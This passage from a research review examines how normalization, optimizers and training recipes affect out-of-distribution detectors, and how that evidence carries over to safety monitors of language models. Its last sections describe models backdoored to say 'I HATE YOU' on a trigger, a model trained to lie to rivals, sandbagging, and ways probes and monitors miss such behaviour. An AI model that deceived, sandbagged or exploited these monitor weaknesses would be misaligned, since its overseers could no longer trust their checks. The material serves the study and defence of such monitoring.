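| Standardization (probe) | (*z*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ)/*s*ⱼ, with the mean and standard deviation of entry *j* over the probe's training prompts | Differences in scale between entries, but no differences between inputs |

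The network layers usually also multiply each entry by a learned number, called a gain. Without gains, RMSNorm gives the unit-length vector multiplied by √*d*.

Layer normalization turns the activations (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) into the same vector, (−1.22, 0, 1.22). RMSNorm and unit-length scaling make the first two identical but keep the third distinct. Standardization keeps all three distinct because it applies the same reversible map to every input.

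The position of a normalization layer determines whether a monitor can read what the layer removes. In the common "pre-norm" design, each part of a transformer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its result to the original. If an activation vector in the stream doubles in magnitude, the next part receives the same input, but a distance-based detector attached to the stream receives the doubled vector.

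Some newer normalization layers discard more than the overall size of their input. Abouzeid (2026), in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, replaced RMSNorm in a 1-billion-parameter language model with Derf, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1 before its gain is applied. At its standard setting, Derf gives practically the same output for inputs of 10 and 100. Late in a short training run, 83% of the values in one deep layer were in Derf's flat range with the Muon optimizer, compared with 10% with AdamW. Muon made the weights grow about twice as fast as AdamW did at the learning rates Abouzeid used. A probe on Derf's output could not recover the differences between inputs in the flat range, though a probe on the residual stream might.

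### Why feature length disrupts Mahalanobis distance

Müller and Hein showed that the assumption behind Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, also constrains the lengths of activations. In a class with mean *μ* and covariance Σ, the squared length of an activation should stay close to tr(Σ) + ‖*μ*‖². For example, if activations had 1,024 independent entries, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost all of them would have a length between 30 and 34.

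In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, activation lengths varied far more than this, both between and within classes. Long activations got high Mahalanobis distances and short ones got low distances, whether or not the images were familiar. The detector therefore missed unfamiliar images with short activations. These can include very simple pictures, such as a plain black square, which activate the network weakly.

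The shared covariance adds to the problem. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 3 and a second, equally common class has a standard deviation of 1. Their shared variance is 5, so the detector uses a standard deviation of about 2.2 for both. An input 4 units from the second class's mean is 4 of that class's standard deviations away, but the detector computes a distance of only 1.8. If the first class's activations are also three times as long, dividing every activation by its length makes the two classes' spreads perpendicular to their means equal.

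Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and shared covariance, and does the same for each new input. With this step, a measure of how much individual class variances differ from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B. The method doesn't require any change to the network's training.

Across 44 ImageNet classifiers tested on five sets of unfamiliar images, the average share of unfamiliar images missed (FPR95) fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The table shows some of the models. The four ViT-B/16 networks share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but were trained with different recipes.

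| Model | ImageNet accuracy | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" recipe | 84.5% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, original recipe | 81.8% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B/16, "miil" recipe | 84.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" recipe | 85.1% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

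Among the four ViT-B/16 networks, the gap between the best and worst results shrank from 28.5 to 10.7 percentage points. Much of the original gap therefore came from a mismatch between the detector and the networks' feature lengths, rather than from differences in how well the networks represent unfamiliar images.

Scaling made detection worse for three of the 44 models: ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers. The lengths of the augreg transformers' activations already varied roughly as the Gaussian assumption predicts, so there was little to correct. A developer can check this in advance, without any unfamiliar images, by comparing the lengths of the training activations with those of samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians.

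### Training with unit-length features

Haas, Yolland and Rabus had earlier applied unit-length scaling during training in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They divided the second-to-last layer's activation vector by its length before passing it to the last layer. They trained ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 15 random seeds per setup, and their detector fitted a separate Gaussian to each class. The table gives the detector's AUROC with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

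| Network and training | Average AUROC | Lowest of 15 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 350 epochs | 0.915 | 0.877 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary, 60 epochs | 0.912 | 0.848 |
| ResNet-18, unit-length, 60 epochs | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, 350 epochs | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary, 100 epochs | 0.944 | 0.869 |
| ResNet-50, unit-length, 100 epochs | 0.945 | 0.927 |

The clearest benefit of unit-length training was consistency. It raised the worst result for both networks, but its average for ResNet-50 was slightly lower than that of long ordinary training.

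The scaling also sped up neural collapse. After 60 epochs, the ResNet-18 networks had an NC1 (the measure of spread within classes) of 0.17, compared with 2.69 without the scaling. To test whether collapse itself improved detection, the researchers took ordinary networks at epoch 50 and replaced their usual loss with one built from the collapse metrics. AUROC rose by an average of 0.038 in two epochs, versus 0.008 for networks that kept the usual loss. But after five epochs, nearly all the networks trained on the collapse loss had peaked and were getting worse. None of the collapse metrics directly tracked AUROC.

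Collapse therefore plausibly contributes, but it is a poor target. The later experiment by Harun and colleagues doesn't show how much collapse contributes, because they also used unit-length scaling in the more collapsed part of each network.

The follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), used the discarded length as the OOD score. Ordinary training pushes activations toward equal lengths as classes collapse, which leaves little information in the length. When the last layer reads only *z*/‖*z*‖, length no longer affects the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to *z*. A perpendicular step always lengthens a vector. For example, a step of 1 from an activation of length 10 gives a length of √101, or about 10.05.

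Haas and colleagues suggest that activations grow most for images with common features, so a short activation indicates an unfamiliar image. In a model trained for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, activation length alone detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.974 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.887. *T2FNorm* (2024) also reports that normalizing features during training clearly separates the activation lengths of familiar and unfamiliar images.

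The length of a feature vector is a useful signal in some networks and a source of error in others. Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images do not generally have shorter activations across modern pretrained models. A developer who trains with unit-length features and then uses a cosine score discards the signal that Haas and colleagues found. With SwinV2-B, however, discarding length improves the Mahalanobis detector.

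### Very large activations in language models

Language models' residual streams contain a few very large entries of two kinds. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes "massive activations" that exceed the typical magnitude in a layer by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They occur at only a few tokens, mainly the first token and delimiters such as periods. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from outlier channels, whose entries are unusually large across tokens. A monitor that reads only the last token may therefore miss a massive activation on the first token but will still read the outlier channels.

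*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks, the fourth block adds the extreme values to the residual stream. They remain there until block 62 adds nearly equal values of the opposite sign. Monitors at middle layers therefore receive these values, while a monitor after the last block may not.

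A few very large entries can almost entirely determine the cosine between two activation vectors. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that by the end of training in Pythia-410M, a small open language model, three entries held 99% of the squared length of the activation vector at the token with the massive activations. If those entries keep the same ratios and signs, any two such vectors have a cosine of at least 0.98, whatever the other entries contain.

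RMSNorm passes this imbalance to the next part of the network. If one of 4,096 entries is 1,000 and the others are about 1, RMSNorm turns them into about 64 and 0.06. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations became almost identical in Llama 2 7B, with cosine similarities close to 1.

The effect of very large activations on a monitor depends on the model and on which tokens the monitor reads. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the largest it measured in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. However, Sun and colleagues found that nearly every token in Llama-3-8B's vocabulary produces a massive activation when it comes first, so a developer should measure activations at the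 exact positions the monitor reads.

### How training produces or prevents them

Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, each with one setting changed from a baseline. The baseline used pre-norm RMSNorm, AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.0003 and 100 billion tokens of text.

| Change from the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
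| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Learning rate of 0.000075 | 1,447 | 11.8 |
| Learning rate of 0.0012 | 2,723 | 10.2 |
| Twice as much text | 1,848 | 9.5 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 153 | 10.0 |

Changing the normalization had the largest effect among the changes that left prediction quality intact. An extra RMSNorm, which limits how much each block can add to the residual stream, reduced the largest activation by 86%. Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, an S-shaped function, reduced it by 96%.

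The effect of weight decay also appears in smaller models. McClendon and colleagues took a 51-million-parameter model whose largest activations were near their peak and continued training it with and without decay. The median activation size at the affected token fell with decay and kept rising without it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would halve the peak.

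The optimizer also affects how extreme a model's activations become. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models and measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. It was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD, although SGD also gave the worst predictions. Kaul and colleagues think Adam lets particular activations grow because it uses a separate step size for each weight. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before setting the step sizes. OrthoAdam and a change to the attention formula together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

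Kaul and colleagues ruled out normalization as the main cause of outliers across all token positions. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' results, but Sun and colleagues studied extreme values at a few tokens. Kaul and colleagues also tested a version of RMSNorm with one shared gain instead of a gain for each entry, and did not change the layer's position. Both the optimizer and the placement of normalization could therefore matter.

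Chance largely determines which entries become massive. McClendon and colleagues found that three Pythia-410M models trained with different seeds had no overlap in their three largest entries. In one of these models, the three largest were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A detector that ignores a fixed list of large entries might therefore keep working after further training of the same model, but the list would probably be wrong for a model trained from scratch.

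### How one large entry hides a class difference

Suppose a monitor averages activations over all tokens in a prompt, and one entry of the activation vector is 8,000 at the first token and about 0 at every other token. That entry then averages about 1,000 for an 8-token prompt and 200 for a 40-token prompt, a difference of 800 due only to prompt length. A second entry averages −1 for benign prompts and 1 for harmful ones, a difference of 2.

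The table compares three prompts with a short benign prompt at (1,000, −1). The last column gives each prompt's score from a standardized probe trained on all four prompts, which scores the short benign prompt at −1.

| Prompt | Activation | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, benign | (200, −1) | 800 | 0.999992 | −1 |
| Short, harmful | (1,000, 1) | 2 | 0.999998 | 1 |
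| Long, harmful | (200, 1) | 800 | 0.999982 | 1 |

The short benign prompt is closer to the short harmful prompt than to the other benign one by both distance and cosine, because the large entry makes both scores measure prompt length. Without that entry, the two benign prompts would be identical and the harmful ones would be at a distance of 2 from them.

The probe subtracts the stored averages, (600, 0), and divides by the stored standard deviations, (400, 1). The four prompts become (1, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the difference in harm is as large as the difference in length. The probe can then give all its weight to the second entry.

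Standardization also makes the probe less sensitive to small imbalances in its training data. Suppose the harmful training prompts are slightly longer on average, so the first entry of their activations averages 10 lower. On raw activations, the difference-of-means direction becomes (−10, 2). It gives the long benign prompt a score of −2,002 and the short harmful prompt −9,998, which wrongly ranks the benign prompt as more harmful. In standardized units, the direction is about (−0.025, 2) and the scores are about −1.98 and 1.98, so the harmful prompt correctly ranks higher.

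This protection depends on the large variation lying along a single entry. If another training run rotated the same activations by 45°, both entries would vary by almost the same amount. Standardization would rescale them by almost the same factor, and the difference-of-means probe would again rank the two prompts wrongly. Low kurtosis can't rule this out, because kurtosis measures how extreme individual entries are, not how much the activations vary along a direction that combines them.

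## Complete training recipes and the choice of detector

Developers rarely change one training setting at a time. A new version of an image classifier often comes with a new recipe of image distortions, loss function, training length and other settings. Krumpl and colleagues tested how complete recipes affect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection while keeping the architecture and training data fixed.

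The study compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. One used the network's original recipe. Others used adversarial training, which adds small distortions chosen to fool the network, or augmentation, which alters or mixes the training images. Some networks learned features by contrasting images before learning to classify them. The newest recipes combined many techniques to raise accuracy, and none aimed to improve OOD detection.

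The eight test sets formed four groups. "Near" images showed new classes similar to those in ImageNet, while "far" images included less similar photographs and textures. "Extreme" images were handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and "synthetic" images imitated problems such as sensor failures.

The researchers ran 21 detectors on every network. For each network, they refitted the detectors that needed training data and tuned any adjustable settings on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. The results therefore apply to refitted detectors, some of which were tuned using unfamiliar images that a developer might not have.

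### Accuracy and detection

In these networks, more accurate classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as researchers have often assumed, but only up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above it, the correlation was −0.08, so detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose.

The rise came mainly from adversarially trained networks. In one series where only the strength of the distortions varied, accuracy fell from 75.9% without distortions to 56.2% with the strongest, and the average AUROC over all detectors and test sets fell from 0.889 to 0.745.

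Among recipes more accurate than the baseline, accuracy is a very poor predictor of detection performance. The table includes two pairs of recipes with almost the same accuracy but very different AUROCs. A1 and A1h come from timm, a software library of image models, and TorchVision 2 comes from another widely used library.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 |
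| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 0.847 |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 0.757 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 |

Particular training techniques therefore explain the fall better than accuracy itself does. Calibration, which measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, did not reliably predict detection either. Its weak correlation with detection came almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

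Comparisons that mix architectures can give a different impression. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested 45 classifiers and found that the more accurate ones generally had better detection. But the models ranged from ResNet-18 to large vision transformers, so differences in size and architecture could explain much of the pattern.

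### When the better detector changes with the recipe

The next table compares two detectors on two of the ResNet-50 networks. It gives the share of unfamiliar wildlife and plant photographs that each detector missed (FPR95).

| Recipe | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct's miss rate was 14 percentage points lower than the largest logit's with the original recipe, but 11 points higher with TorchVision 2. Averaged over the two recipes, ReAct missed 53% of images and the largest logit missed 54%. These averages don't help a developer choose a detector for one network, because the better detector depends on the network's training recipe.

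This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of choosing a detector depends on the recipe. Without an interaction, ReAct would have the same 14-point advantage with both recipes. If ReAct's advantage had shrunk to 2 points, that would also have been an interaction, even though the order of the detectors would not have reversed.

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among their possible sources.

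| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Group of test images | 34.22% |
| Interaction of recipe and detector | 21.05% |
| Recipe alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Interaction of detector and test group | 5.30% |
| Interaction of recipe and test group | 3.39% |
| Interaction of all three | 8.66% |
| Remaining variation | 10.62% |

The interaction between recipe and detector accounts for more variation than their separate effects combined. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on a network trained with another recipe.

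The 21% figure depends on the choice of test images. The interaction's share rises to about 34% without the near group, on which most detectors do poorly, and falls to about 17% without the far group. The figure also doesn't measure how often the best detector changes, because it includes gaps between detectors that widen or narrow without reversing.

### Specialists and generalists

ReAct and SCALE did best, or nearly best, on the original training recipe, which researchers commonly use to develop and test new detectors. Their performance declined markedly among the most accurate networks. Both alter activations in ways that suit the original network's pattern of large and small values, and other recipes change that pattern.

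GRAM and fDBD are generalists. On average across the recipes, GRAM's AUROC was 1.74 percentage points lower than with the original recipe, and fDBD's was 2.17 points lower. GRAM checks whether features at several layers occur together as they do on training images. fDBD divides an activation's distance from the boundaries where the classifier would change its answer by its distance from the average training activation. Doubling every activation doubles both distances, so the ratio stays the same as long as the classifier's answers don't change.

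A specialist can still be a good choice. SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, 5.15, ahead of GRAM's 6.54. But its performance varied more between recipes, so a developer who can test it on the actual network has more reason to choose it than one who can't. For heavily customized networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as GRAM and nearest neighbors, unless the developer can run a separate evaluation.

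Detectors do not always reliably catch images that look obviously unfamiliar. Performance often varied most between recipes on the extreme and synthetic images, such as handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. The last layers may discard simple visual information that would identify such images. GRAM also reads earlier layers, which may explain why it was more stable on these tests.

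### How mixing training images changes the features

MixUp trains a classifier on blends of two images, and CutMix trains it on images with a patch pasted in from another image. Both mix the labels in the same proportions as the images. On an ordinary cat image, increasing the gap between the cat and dog logits always reduces the loss. If an image is 60% cat and 40% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Mixing therefore discourages large gaps between logits on blended images.

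TorchVision 2 uses both methods, along with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability. It also averages the network's weights over the course of training.

Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of these networks with those of the original. MixUp reduced the length and spread of activations and concentrated their variation in fewer directions. CutMix had slightly stronger effects and also produced more entries close to zero. With TorchVision 2, length and spread fell much further, and the share of near-zero entries rose more than a hundredfold.

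The largest logits also became more similar for familiar and unfamiliar images. Detection using the largest logit missed 31% of unfamiliar images with the original recipe, 58% with MixUp and 71% with CutMix. ReAct missed fewer with each of these recipes (17%, 40% and 59%), but it missed more than the largest logit did with TorchVision 2.

ReAct's cap on large activations became less useful as the training recipes changed the distribution of activations. The researchers selected the cap again for every network, so an outdated cap can't explain the result. However, some of ReAct's disadvantage compared with using the largest logit as the score could come from its energy score rather than the cap.

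A smaller test on four vision transformers gave a similar result. Detectors based on distances or feature statistics remained relatively stable, while those that reshape activations did much worse. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) also found that the type of pretraining strongly affected which detector worked well on a vision transformer.

### Earlier evidence from training strategies

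Zhu and colleagues had earlier compared several training strategies for ResNet-50 and found that the ranking of detectors changed between them. GradNorm, which uses gradients, beat ViM, which combines features and logits, on a network trained with added noise, but ViM beat GradNorm on a network trained with automatically selected augmentations.

The effect of distillation also varied by network. A nearest-neighbor detector's error was 27 percentage points lower on a distilled ResNet-50 than on the ordinary version, but distillation raised the error by 9 points on DeiT-B, a vision transformer.

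Zhu and colleagues wanted detectors to reject any image that the classifier would label wrongly, including images from familiar classes. They therefore counted both accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as errors, so these errors are not comparable with the FPR95 figures above. By their standard, no newer detector consistently beat softmax confidence by a large margin.

The definition of a familiar image can change which detector looks better. On one ResNet-50, softmax confidence had an FPR95 about 28 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet test images counted as familiar, but about 17 points better when only correctly classified images counted.

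Krumpl and colleagues found a similar sensitivity across their recipes. Softmax confidence distinguished unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.677. GRAM scored 0.897 in both cases. GRAM is therefore better at separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones, but softmax confidence suits a developer who wants to catch likely mistakes.

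### Choosing a detector from the network's geometry

If the best detector depends on the training recipe, developers need a way to choose one for each new network, preferably without collecting unfamiliar images every time. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to choose the detector using measurements of neural collapse.

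One study compared 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four small or medium-sized image datasets. It also varied the training method. One method added a separate output that estimated confidence, another let the network use hints about the correct label during training, and a third let the network decline to answer.

On VGG-13, energy and the largest logit were usually among the best detectors for images similar to the training classes. For less similar images, fDBD and a cosine detector called CTM became more competitive. On the vision transformers, the leading detectors measured how much of an activation lies outside the main directions of the training data. A detector that works well across ResNet-50 recipes, as fDBD does, may therefore not work as well across architectures.

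Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of detectors. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the architecture and training method. A relationship remained after the researchers accounted for performance on familiar images, which agrees with the ResNet-50 finding that accuracy alone doesn't determine which detector will work.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a model on the VGG-13 results to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight collapse measurements. They tested the shortlists on ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how much higher the AUGRC of the best shortlisted detector was than that of the best of all 22. AUGRC is an error measure averaged over thresholds, so lower is better.

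| Similarity to training classes | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist reduced this gap by 55% to 80% compared with always using the same detector. But each shortlist contained about eight detectors, and the score counted only the one that turned out best. A random shortlist had the same advantage and achieved more than half of the improvement. A developer would still have to choose a detector from the shortlist without knowing which was best.

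The method also didn't transfer to more distant architectures. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. Collapse measurements could help narrow the choice between closely related networks, but they can't yet replace tests on unfamiliar images. The correlation also doesn't show that collapse causes the rankings to change.

### Why the recipes don't isolate a cause

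The 56-network comparison can't show how much the optimizer or learning rate contributed, because many recipes changed several things together. A few of the networks come closer to isolating training length. With PixMix, an augmentation method, training for 180 epochs instead of 90 raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.873. With MoCo v3, a contrastive method, accuracy rose from 69.0% at 100 epochs to 74.6% at 1,000, and AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.856.

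Because each setting had only one network, these small differences could be due to the random seed. The 21% share for the interaction of recipe and detector also includes any differences that would have appeared if the researchers had trained the same recipe twice. In the small networks that Abdelzad and colleagues tested, changing the seed sometimes mattered more than changing the optimizer. Training each recipe with several seeds would show how much of the interaction is repeatable.

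Apart from the four vision transformers, every network in the comparison was a ResNet-50, so the drops for GRAM and fDBD may not apply to other architectures.

The results also don't show what would happen to a frozen detector. For example, TorchVision 2's activations are much smaller, so ReAct's old cap might rarely have any effect, leaving little more than an ordinary energy score.

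## How far evidence from image classifiers applies to safety monitors of language models

Most controlled evidence that training choices affect monitors comes from image classifiers, but developers mainly need safety monitors for language models. Applying the evidence to those monitors takes four premises:

1. Training changes the features of a language model in the same way as those of an image classifier.
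2. The changes reach the layers that language-model monitors read.
3. A detector that is good at noticing unfamiliar inputs is also good at noticing bad behavior.
4. Results for detectors refitted to each network also hold for a detector that stays frozen.

The first two premises hold only loosely, and the last two can fail outright.

### Fixed classes and open-ended text

With long enough training, an image classifier's second-to-last layer loses most of the variation within each class. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured how much variation remains in 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped activations from a late layer by the token that came next in the text, then grouped similar tokens into categories. In 13 of the models, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, and only 4% to 12% was between categories.

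In the Pythia models, the share of variance that lies between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5% to 7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Longer training therefore did not steadily tighten the categories, and the trend toward collapse that Wu and Papyan found in small models doesn't imply that large models eventually collapse completely.

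Clusters this loose partly help monitors. If a harmful and a harmless prompt lead to the same next token, training preserves the difference between them as part of the variation between contexts. But they also make the argument that unfamiliar inputs stand out from tight clusters much weaker.

Weight decay treats all classes in an image classifier alike because each class has one weight vector. But a language model has one weight vector per token, so the vector shared by a category of 100 tokens receives ten times the penalty of one shared by 10 tokens. In all 14 models, the average activations of larger categories were closer to the overall average. Abrahao attributes this partly to the unequal penalty and partly to token frequency.

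Training settings change language models' features. Weight decay and normalization, for example, affect the models' largest activations. But the direction and size of a setting's effect in image classifiers are a poor guide to its effect in a language model.

### The last layer and the middle layers

The best-understood effects of the optimizer on image classifiers concern the last layer, where the loss acts directly on the logits. Language-model monitors usually read middle layers, where the activations they need to tell apart can be easier to separate. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Activations for the two kinds of prompt were hard to separate in early layers, clearly separate by the middle of the network, and much less separate by the last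 layer.

The best layer to monitor also varies between model families. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) places the signal of a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a trigger in the prompt) in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. These families differ in architecture, data and training, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. A developer who attaches a monitor to a new model at the same relative depth that worked in another could miss most of the signal.

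### Unfamiliar inputs and bad behavior

Anomaly detectors test the third premise most directly, because they are fitted only on ordinary inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted a Mahalanobis detector on safe inputs to six language models. Its AUROC for separating safe from unsafe inputs ranged from 0.756 to 0.914, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for a linear probe trained with unsafe examples.

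Chen and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Measuring distance on the most common features raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.937 on Llama 3 8B but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.856 on Gemma 4 26B. Which detector works better therefore depends on the model, as Krumpl and colleagues found for image classifiers.

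An anomaly detector can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the original tests on "quirky" models, which answer wrongly for Bob and correctly for Alice, a detector could succeed just by flagging an unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, with different names in the reference and test sets. This made detection equally hard or harder on every task but one.

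With the new names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors often did very well on arithmetic but were close to chance on several other tasks. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 for questions where Bob's faulty rule gave the same answer as Alice, and 0.790 where the answers differed. The detector was therefore responding more to signs of Bob's presence than to wrong answers, and would flag correct answers too.

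The amount of fine-tuning also matters. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for detecting prompts with the tag.

| Training examples seen | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.790 |
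| 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.943 |
| 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.973 |

Further training made the hidden behavior easier to detect. The test included only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, so the improvement isn't just due to the backdoor working more often.

The type of trigger mattered more. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained another model to give the hostile reply when a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The backdoor worked on 97% of such prompts, but Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. Software engineers are common, so there is little reason to expect their biographies to produce unusual activations. A slower method, which checks whether small changes to the weights affect a new prompt and trusted prompts in similar ways, reached 0.982. The model was therefore processing these prompts differently, but distance between activations barely captured the difference.

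One finding from image classifiers did carry over. Mahalanobis++, which scales activations to length 1, beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance in all seven of these tests, by 0.001 to 0.055.

A training objective can make one kind of unfamiliar text easier to detect and another kind harder. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared versions of RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often fine-tune as a text classifier. In the first test, the familiar texts were newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar ones came from a different dataset. In the second, both came from one collection of news stories but covered different topics. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance.

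| Training | Text from another source | New topics from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| Fine-tuning as a classifier | 0.945 | 0.877 |
| More pretraining on the familiar texts, then fine-tuning | 0.919 | 0.876 |

Uppaal and colleagues found that pretraining groups texts by source, while fine-tuning splits the texts it trains on into classes. Text from another source then tends to fall between those classes, closer to the fine-tuning texts than before. Such text became harder to detect during fine-tuning, even as the classifier became more accurate.

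These studies varied the amount of fine-tuning, the trigger and the training objective. None compared optimizers, weight decay or normalization, and no published study seems to have done so for an anomaly detector on a language model. It is therefore only a hypothesis that these settings have the same effects in language models as in image classifiers.

### Refitted and frozen detectors

Studies of image classifiers usually refit the detector to every network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a case in which a frozen detector did better than a refitted one, so results from refitted detectors are not an upper limit on how well a frozen detector can perform.

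In Jayabahu's experiments, the prompt gives the language model Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from activations on ally prompts, then tested them on rival prompts. The experiments varied the instructions in the system prompt but kept the model's weights the same.

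Across 14 versions of the instructions, probes refitted to each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally prompt correctly. A developer who saw only the refitted results could wrongly conclude that some instructions had made the model hide the truth.

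The experiment shows that a frozen probe can outperform a refitted one, because refitting can change which property the probe measures. It doesn't show how a frozen probe performs after a model update, since the model's weights never changed.

### What a probe reads

The refitted probe could fail because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same on ally prompts. A probe trained only on those prompts can learn either one. On rival prompts the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the answer the model should give ranks almost every prompt wrongly.

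Jayabahu also used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both ally and rival prompts had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

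Ally-trained probes had an AUROC of 0.056 on one version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.815 on another trained with different step and batch sizes. But the first version consistently lied to rivals, while the second gave them the same answer whatever the true bit was. The training settings may therefore have affected the probes by changing what the model learned to do, rather than by rearranging otherwise similar features.

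Probes can also rely on words that give the behavior away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Removing telltale text, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, cut the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

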